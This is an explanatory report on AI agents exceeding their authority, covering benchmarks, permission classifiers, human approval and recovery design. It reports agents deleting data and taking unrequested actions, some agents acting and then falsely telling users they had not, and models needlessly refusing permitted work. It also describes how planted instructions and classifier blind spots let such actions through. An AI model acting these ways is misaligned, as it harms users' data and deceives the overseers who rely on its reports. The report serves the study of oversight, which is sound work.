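Most of these runs would have looked like successes to a user who checked only the result. Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task, 1,209 included an unauthorized action. The combinations that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their authority. More reasoning didn't help either, as the rate of unauthorized actions was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

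Agents showed little sign of being more careful when an unauthorized action would cause harm. The benchmark includes 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the action would directly cause harm, such as a privacy breach, a financial loss or data loss that is hard to reverse. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Because "harm" here includes more than irreversible damage, these figures do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

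In 118 of the tasks, an outsider has planted malicious instructions or a forged approval in the material the agent reads. An agent that obeys them has been attacked, so this is not overreach in the sense used so far. Excluding these tasks would probably not lower the rate, though. In 87 pairs comparing malicious with ordinary pressure, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs under malicious pressure and 23.5% under ordinary pressure. One possible reason is that developers train models to recognize attacks and harmful requests, while an untidy inbox or a handy shortcut looks like a normal part of the task.

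Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field. But it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks they understand better. The simulated user is also always available and always knows the right answer, while real users are sometimes asleep, change their minds, or approve whatever the agent suggests.

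The rate in ordinary work is probably lower than 19.2%, because Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong and put some pressure to overstep into every one. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one therefore seems too strong. But they may also have missed some violations, because they count only the unauthorized actions listed in the contract and stop each run after about five minutes, which is too short for failures that develop over days.

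Even a much lower rate would be a problem for expensive, irreversible actions. Suppose agents overstep a thousand times less often in ordinary work, or about once in 5,200 tasks. Under the decision rule, with $500,000 at stake, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 7,400, even after allowing for the engineer's mistaken refusals. If wrong deletions are also as common as 1 in 5,200, the agent should still ask.

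### Judging an action and carrying it out

An agent might overstep because it doesn't recognize the limit, or because it recognizes the limit and crosses it anyway. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) offers some evidence on this by comparing models' statements about an action with what they do when they have the tools to take it.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the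 image permanently.

Ten models judged every scenario five times. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate at which they chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest drop amounts to ten fewer trials out of 60, since there were twelve pairs with five trials of each. Raising the stakes lowered the rate by 0 to 65 points, and whether other people would see the result made little difference for most models.

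Whether the user had requested the action had by far the largest effect. When the request was removed from the instruction, every model's rate of taking the action fell by at least 78 points. This is hard to reconcile with AuthorizationBench, where agents often did things that nobody had requested.

Part of the explanation may be that models behave differently when they carry out a task than when they judge a proposed action. Pochampally gave the models the 48 scenarios used for this comparison as tasks, with simulated tools and no proposed action to assess. The models could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

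The lower rates would be less worrying if models that plan their own actions were finding safer ones that need no permission, but this probably explains only a small part of the drop. The models used the tool from the original scenario in 60% to 84% of cases, and two reviewers who examined a sample of these tool calls estimated that about 95% carried out the action the scenario had proposed. The second setting also differs from the first in that its instructions never mention permission and its answer has a different format, and the experiment can't show which difference matters.

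Asking an agent what it would do is a poor test of its behavior. If the engineer describes the storage volume and asks whether the agent would delete it without checking, the agent may well say it would ask first, but it may still delete the volume without asking during the actual clean-up. The answers also vary with the format of the question. Changing the format without changing the meaning moved the rate of acting by 4 points in Claude Opus 4.8 and by more than 52 in GPT-OSS-20B.

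Models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled each case, and they correctly decided whether to act or ask between 97.3% and 100% of the time, with the two kinds of cases weighted equally. Their few errors were unnecessary questions. All three also decided correctly at each of 17 points in simulated retail customer service.

This suggests telling the agent "never delete a volume that has no snapshot" instead of "delete unused volumes", since it can look up whether a snapshot exists. But the incidents also involved explicit instructions. Lemkin's project was under a freeze, and Yue had told her agent to wait. The test cases probably differed because they were short, with a clearly visible rule and a single decision to make. An agent that is hours into a session may no longer have the rule in its context, or may meet a situation that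 the rule doesn't mention, as the one at PocketOS did.

DelegationBench has serious limits. Its human judgments came from three computer science students, who were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Whether the user had asked for an action also mattered less to the students than to the models. The students' votes to go ahead fell only from 81% to 53% when the user had not asked, so some of what looks like good judgment in the models may be excessive caution.

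A review also found that 13 of the 24 matched pairs about stakes or reversibility changed something else as well, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13 pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks from about 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rises to 100. The effects of irreversibility, which range from 16.7 to 63.3 points, show that models react to irreversibility in these scenarios, but a company can't use them to predict how an agent will treat a storage volume.

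### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes a user authorizes an action, but the agent then learns something that should make it stop. For example, an engineer may approve deleting a volume labeled "unused", and the agent then finds a billing record that names the finance team. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on situations like this.

The benchmark consists of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version contains a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as missing information, a broken tool or two contradictory records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

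The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped.

Models did worst when the evidence conflicted, averaging 28%. The storage clean-up is such a case, because the label and the billing record disagree. Models did best, at 67%, when they lacked a tool they needed, perhaps because a missing tool is hard to overlook. When the problem came to light only during the task, in 74% of the failures the agent carried on after receiving the warning sign in a tool's output.

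The models also took no more care when the task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved altering data, sending messages or moving money, and in 61.8% of those that only required a report. DelegationBench found that irreversibility does make models hesitate, but its models were judging a proposed action, and it compared two versions of the same scenario. Liu and colleagues compared different tasks, and many changes to data are reversible. The two results are compatible if models recognize an irreversible action when someone points it out but don't look for one while they are working.

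Some agents noticed a problem only after they had acted. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Canceling first would have left a real traveler without a ticket. In another task, three models ordered a $5 million transfer that they should have stopped, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

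In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user it had not. Some models did this much more often than others. GPT-5.1 did it in about one in ten of the runs in which the task would have changed something. A company that relies on the agent's summary to find mistakes would miss these cases, so it needs to read the log of tool calls instead.

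### Telling an agent that it may quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested, in twelve models, whether telling agents they are allowed to stop is enough to keep them from pressing on.

The experiment used 144 simulated scenarios in which the user means well but leaves out something important. For example, a user asks the agent to give a delivery worker named Alice Smith access to a smart lock, but it is unclear which Alice Smith the user means. Each model received one of three sets of instructions. The first was a standard prompt that did not mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

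Offering the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 points. The firm instruction raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect was largest for Claude 4 Sonnet, which quit 72% of the tasks and whose safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Some smaller open models hardly reacted. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never quit under the firm instruction, and its safety score fell slightly.

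An agent can abandon 72% of its tasks and remain almost as helpful as before because the designers chose scenarios that would provoke failures. Without the option to quit, the models averaged only about 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had little helpfulness to lose by stopping. In ordinary work, where most tasks are fine, the same instruction could make agents abandon many tasks they should complete, since an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence of an action. The experiment is good evidence for adding such an instruction to risky, vaguely specified tasks, but it provides little evidence about other work.

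### Newer models

All of these tests used models that developers have since replaced. The most recent, AuthorizationBench, included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and the newest model in the quitting experiment was GPT-5. None of the tests included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the measured rates may not hold for the strongest models available in late 2026.

The evidence is mixed on whether progress alone would solve the problem. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. Within a single model, success on one version of a task pair did not make success on the other more likely. Restraint seems to improve when developers work on it, not automatically with greater ability. Better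 scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in real use.

### Needless questions and refusals

An agent can also fail by stopping when it should have gone ahead. AuthorizationBench does not count this error, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score for staying within its authority. DelegationBench does count it, by comparing each model with the majority of the three students. The results for five of the ten models show both errors:

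| Model | Acted when the students would have stopped | Stopped when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

All ten models stopped needlessly in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where the students would have acted. Pochampally cites two other benchmarks with similar results. In AgentBoundary, models were good at blocking unauthorized actions but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. In SteerBench-Work, models that reviewed proposed actions held up legitimate work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

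"Stopping" in the table includes both asking and refusing, which have very different costs. In the storage example, a question takes $5 of the engineer's time, while a refusal to delete an unused volume wastes $1,440 over three years. Needlessly asking about one unused volume in five costs an average of $1 per volume, while refusing to delete one in five costs an average of $288 if nobody follows up.

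The kind of question an agent asks also affects how much the user has to do. Pochampally answered the models' questions with a plain yes and let them continue. When the question was a simple request for permission, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When the question was about timing, a yes was enough only a third of the time, and in the other cases the user would have had to write a fuller answer. An agent that asks "May I permanently delete this volume?" therefore takes less of the engineer's time than one that asks whether now is a good moment to delete it.

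The table only partly supports a trade-off between the two errors, in which a more cautious agent oversteps less and interrupts more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looks more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-OSS-20B did worse than Claude Sonnet 5 on both errors. It both acted and stopped in the wrong places, and telling it to be more careful would not correct that. Such an agent might ask for approval to delete an empty test volume because the command contains the word "permanently", and then delete the finance team's disk because the engineer had called the job a clean-up.

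## Does human approval make an irreversible action safe?

Agents ask at the wrong moments and sometimes don't ask when they should, so companies put a reviewer between the agent and its actions. The reviewer has usually been a person, as it was by default in Claude Code until August 2026. Anthropic then made "auto mode", in which a permission classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on most plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which people were much worse reviewers than the classifier.

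### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

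Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Using both reviewers would have helped very little, as the overlap between their decisions shows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
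|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester to the classifier raises the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognize too.

People in general may not be this bad at reviewing commands. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users let it run for longer. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a deletion command than an engineer whose company depends on the database. Unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, the drop over the session may also have occurred because the testers who had already clicked through fifty prompts were hastier to begin with.

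But the commands were obviously dangerous, and a reviewer who overlooks one is unlikely to stop a deletion that looks routine unless she knows what is on the disk. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people stop reading confirmation prompts. But he points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks.

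Anthropic also compared sessions from real work in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users were risking real systems, which answers one objection to the experiment. However, they chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages don't cover sessions that nobody flagged. "Manual" is also a loose description, because by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. A person may therefore never have seen some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions.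 The comparison is a useful measure of manual approval as people practice it, but careful approval could do better.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, unless people review a few important changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

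### What a catch rate is worth

The earlier decision rule shows how much the reviewer's quality matters. Suppose again that a wrong deletion costs $500,000 and asking for approval costs $5, and ignore mistaken refusals for now. The last column assumes that the agent is wrong once in 1,000 deletions, so the average loss without review is $500 per deletion.

| Reviewer | Wrong deletions caught | Asking pays if the chance of error is above | Average loss remaining |
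|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 in 5,000 | $475 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 1 in 13,600 | $432 |
| Engineer in the earlier example | 50% | 1 in 50,000 | $250 |
| Permission classifier | 89% | 1 in 89,000 | $55 |

An agent should ask a worse reviewer less often because asking does less good, but that doesn't make it safe for the agent to act alone. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, asking the average tester is well worth the $5 it costs, because it prevents an average loss of $68. But an average loss of $432 remains, so approval doesn't make the deletion safe.

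Mistaken refusals can make a weak reviewer worse than no reviewer. If the average tester also refused 2% of correct deletions, and each refusal cost $1,440, asking for approval would save money only if the agent was wrong more than about once in 2,000 deletions. For an agent that is wrong once in 5,000, asking would cost more than it saved, even though each deletion would still carry an average loss of $100.

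The classifier also needs only a little computing power to check an action, and none of the engineer's time. It actually costs well under $5, so it is worth running even when the risk is lower than the table suggests.

### What permission classifiers miss

The 89% applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. Agents more often overstep with commands that look normal, and classifiers do worse on these.

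Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures from March 2026 for an earlier version of auto mode. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and withholds the tools' output because attackers may have planted instructions in it. A fast check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the fast check blocked.

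On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A classifier could make the same error with the engineer's request to clean up unused storage. The classifier also doesn't receive tool outputs, so it wouldn't have the billing record that names the finance team.

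Outside testers working with Anthropic later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Changes made in response reduced its miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%.

An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about which objects the agent was allowed to act on. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague.

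Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. None of the three blocked forbidden actions at a reliably different rate from permitted ones, so these tasks gave no clear evidence that the classifiers could distinguish the two.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. With more capable models, the Codex and Qwen Code classifiers had about the same number of misses or slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 out of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second check, which the program treats as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked far more permitted actions.

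The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule they broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which objects the agent could change, the three products' miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the products wrongly blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted actions. The agents also proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence.

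Even with a clear rule, a classifier may fail if it can't identify the object a command affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, like the command to delete a storage volume. A common checking procedure, tested with several models, missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when it had clear rules but no tool output. It missed 4% when it also had the output showing whose job it was. Withholding tool output protects a classifier against planted instructions, but also hides facts the classifier needs for decisions like this one.

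The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real engineer may not know that the finance team has a disk in the account, in which case she can't write the rule that protects it, but she could ask around. Since the classifier is the more attentive reviewer, the best reason to involve a person may be what that person knows or can find out.

### Approving less and interrupting more

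People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude classified each call from the surrounding context. The study also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

In the sample, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But customers may have review steps that Anthropic can't observe. Many of the riskiest calls may also have been tests.

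About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. The published figures do not include how many of those a person approved. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, as long as somebody is in a position to intervene.

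Interrupting an agent works for errors that build up or can be repaired. But an interruption, like an off-switch, comes too late for a single irreversible command, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons give little evidence that users would spot a dangerous command in time. A user who moves from approving actions to interrupting them gives up little protection on most actions, but nearly all of it on the 0.8% that are irreversible, where an approval prompt is most valuable.

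### Why people approve things they shouldn't

Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The 3% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people use their judgment when asked about something they have a view on. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and recommends reviewing a whole plan instead. For the storage clean-up, a plan helps only if it lists the volumes, since "Delete unused volumes" would probably pass as easily as a plan as it did as an instruction.

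Some users avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts their software showed them. The paper also analyzes more than a million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and clinicians who received more repeats for the same patient also accepted fewer reminders.

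Clinicians were more likely to ignore reminders when more arrived together and when more of them were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore them, and new reminders did not lose their effect over time, so "fatigue" may be a misleading name for this. If the same is true of approving agents' actions, even a rested engineer will approve a long list of nearly identical deletions without checking each one.

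People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people need more evidence before they report a rare target, but don't become worse at telling targets from other objects. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern. Reading a command is different from searching an image, but an engineer whose last 200 approvals were all correct has learned to expect that the next one will be too.

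This may partly explain why people did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve or block each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. The wrong actions were common, the session was short, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Even so, 35% of this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

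A prompt can also mislead a reviewer who does read it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, probably far more often than in a real product, so the results don't apply directly to real use. But an agent that tells an engineer a volume is "orphaned, safe to delete" is making the same kind of suggestion, and the engineer has probably never seen the disk.

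Effort does not guarantee a good review either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In the storage volume case, an engineer could confirm that the disk is unattached, check its size and age, and confidently approve the deletion without asking who last used it.

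### What makes approval work better

Asking for approval less often could make human review safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. The paper's results come from modeling, not from experiments with people. Microsoft has taken a similar position, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and would send only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. If 0.8% of an agent's tool calls are irreversible, an agent that asks only about those would request approval for four of every 500 calls.

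But showing people fewer prompts won't be enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Its members had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In another group, a model handled routine actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

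The contents of the prompt matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contains raw invoice data. The request looks fine by itself because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

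Each volunteer used one of four screens. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The rate was 43% when the screen showed the exact details of the tool call, and 33% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth screen organized the same facts around the consequence of the action, and the rate was 24%, though the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the fourth screen (86%) than with the first (92%).

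A good prompt for the storage volume would therefore show the engineer's own instruction, when the disk was last attached to a server, which department pays for it and whether a snapshot exists. These facts should come from AWS's records, not the agent's summary. But more detail is not always better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new way of displaying an agent's steps made people more confident in their decisions without making their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

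Reviewers need time to use this information. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the simplest screen and 33 seconds with the best one. A delay alone is not enough, since forcing people to wait did not eliminate misses in experiments on rare targets. The engineer may need a day to hear back from the finance team, so the agent must be able to leave the volume alone and continue with other work.

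A reviewer must also be able to reject an action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. An engineer whose manager judges her by how much storage she frees up may meet the first three and still approve too many deletions. It helps to give reviewers options besides approval and rejection. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return control to a person, who can change an action's details or add context before it runs.

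Finally, a company can test its reviewers with fake requests. Airports in many countries do something similar, using software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train screeners and measure their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra images with known targets into a search task and told participants afterward where the target was. Participants then found more of the real, rare targets. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the added ones, so a fake request should look like the mistakes the company actually fears, such as deleting a disk that another team uses once a quarter.

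The fake requests would also let a team measure the catch rate used in the decision rule instead of guessing it. Anthropic's vendor measured its testers' catch rate this way, by changing a prompt's text so that approving it did nothing. Thirty such prompts, spread over several months, would be enough to distinguish an engineer who catches half of the wrong deletions from one who catches 90% of them.

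## Can actions be made recoverable, so that less trust is needed?

Even an engineer who catches 90% of wrong deletions misses one in ten. The company can also reduce the loss from each mistake, so that neither the agent nor the engineer has to be nearly as accurate.

Database engineers have worked on recovery for decades, but agent researchers have mostly neglected it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of them. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

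### Saving a copy first

The simplest protection is to copy the data before changing it. A snapshot taken just before the deletion would have saved everything on the finance team's disk, because the disk wasn't attached to any server, so nothing could write to it after the snapshot. With a disk in regular use, the company would lose whatever its servers wrote after the last snapshot.

A snapshot taken before a deletion may not finish, or it may leave out something the data depends on. Someone may also delete it in the next clean-up, since old snapshots cost money. The program that sends the delete command should therefore first confirm that the snapshot exists.

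Restoring a saved copy of an agent doesn't bring back a disk it deleted; that takes a copy of the data. Zhai and colleagues distinguish what an agent has read and concluded from what it has changed in the outside world. Software can always rewind the first by cutting off the end of the agent's context, but this may not stop the agent from repeating its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a language model's analysis of 95 failed runs, all from test environments. According to that analysis, restoring the agent to a point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An agent that assumes a disk is unused because it has been unattached for forty days will probably delete it again after a restart.

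### Delaying the deletion

A recycle bin gives people time to notice a mistake, but it has gaps. According to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, a deleted volume that matches no retention rule is permanently deleted at once, and the first rule a customer creates may not take effect immediately. AWS also sends its "volume deleted" notice only when the volume leaves the bin, so a company that relies on this notice to catch mistakes will learn of them too late to recover the volume.

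The delay also has to cover the route the agent uses. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately, and the agent used the API. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too. Someone still has to restore the volume within those 48 hours. According to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on Railway's support forum, volumes are restored through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. If the email arrives on a Friday evening, they may not read it until Monday, after the 48 hours have passed.

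Delay also costs money. AWS charges the same for a volume in the bin as for one in use, so the company saves nothing until the retention period ends. That is a reason to choose a short period, even though the finance team's disk would need a long one.

### Trial runs

A trial run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Railway, for example, can collect changes into a list for a person to review before any take effect. This helps when a command does more than expected, such as deleting a volume's backups along with the volume.

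It doesn't help when the command does exactly what the agent expects but the agent is wrong about who needs the data. The trial option in AWS's delete command is even narrower. According to AWS's *DeleteVolume*, it checks whether the caller has the required permissions. The agent in the storage example has them, so the check would pass.

### Compensating for an action

Sometimes a second action can make up for the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, the report that introduced the database design behind Zhai and colleagues' categories, use the example of a customer who books seats on several flights. If the database treated the whole booking as one indivisible operation, other customers would have to wait until it was finished. In a saga, the bookings are separate steps T1 to Tn, with compensating steps C1, C2 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either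 every step runs, or the system stops after some step Tj and runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

The compensating step for a reservation subtracts one from the number of reserved seats rather than restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked or canceled in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the original action.

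A compensating step can also fail. If it has a bug, the system can neither finish the job nor back out of it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative version of the step or having a programmer repair it by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical.

Before an agent can compensate for an action, it has to know whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting the connection after a server had made a change but before it could confirm the change. Two small open models completed 84% of the runs that didn't have this fault, but they recovered from it in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When the software simply repeated the call, it duplicated the effect in 53% of trials, for example by sending a wire transfer twice.

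Repeating a payment does further harm, but repeating the deletion of a volume does not, because the volume is already gone. The usual way to prevent duplicates is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognize a repeat. This eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose servers checked the keys. The keys made no difference in six others, where the servers had no protection against duplicates. Commercial models showed a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

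### Limiting what the agent can reach

Narrow credentials prevent an agent from taking actions that its task doesn't require. Railway offers access tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or a single project and environment. The token the PocketOS agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

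An agent that cleans up storage needs a credential that lets it delete some volumes but not others. The company could limit deletion to volumes that somebody has tagged as temporary. This works as long as people tag volumes correctly and the agent can't change the tags itself.

A spending limit caps how much money an agent's mistakes can lose, though it doesn't prevent them. If an agent can pay out at most $200 a day, and every payment is wrong for a month before anyone notices, the company loses at most about $6,000. The limit has to apply to total spending, because a per-payment limit still allows any number of smaller payments. Deletions cost nothing to carry out, so a spending limit doesn't restrict them. The equivalent for deletions is a cap on the number of storage volumes the agent may delete per day.

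Backups help only if the same mistake can't destroy them. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's separate off-site copies saved PocketOS's data. AWS's recycle bin protects better against this, because nobody can manually delete a volume from it. But an agent with permission to edit the retention rules could remove the rule before deleting the volume. AWS's *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (2022) announced a lock against such changes, initially for rules that cover snapshots and machine images.

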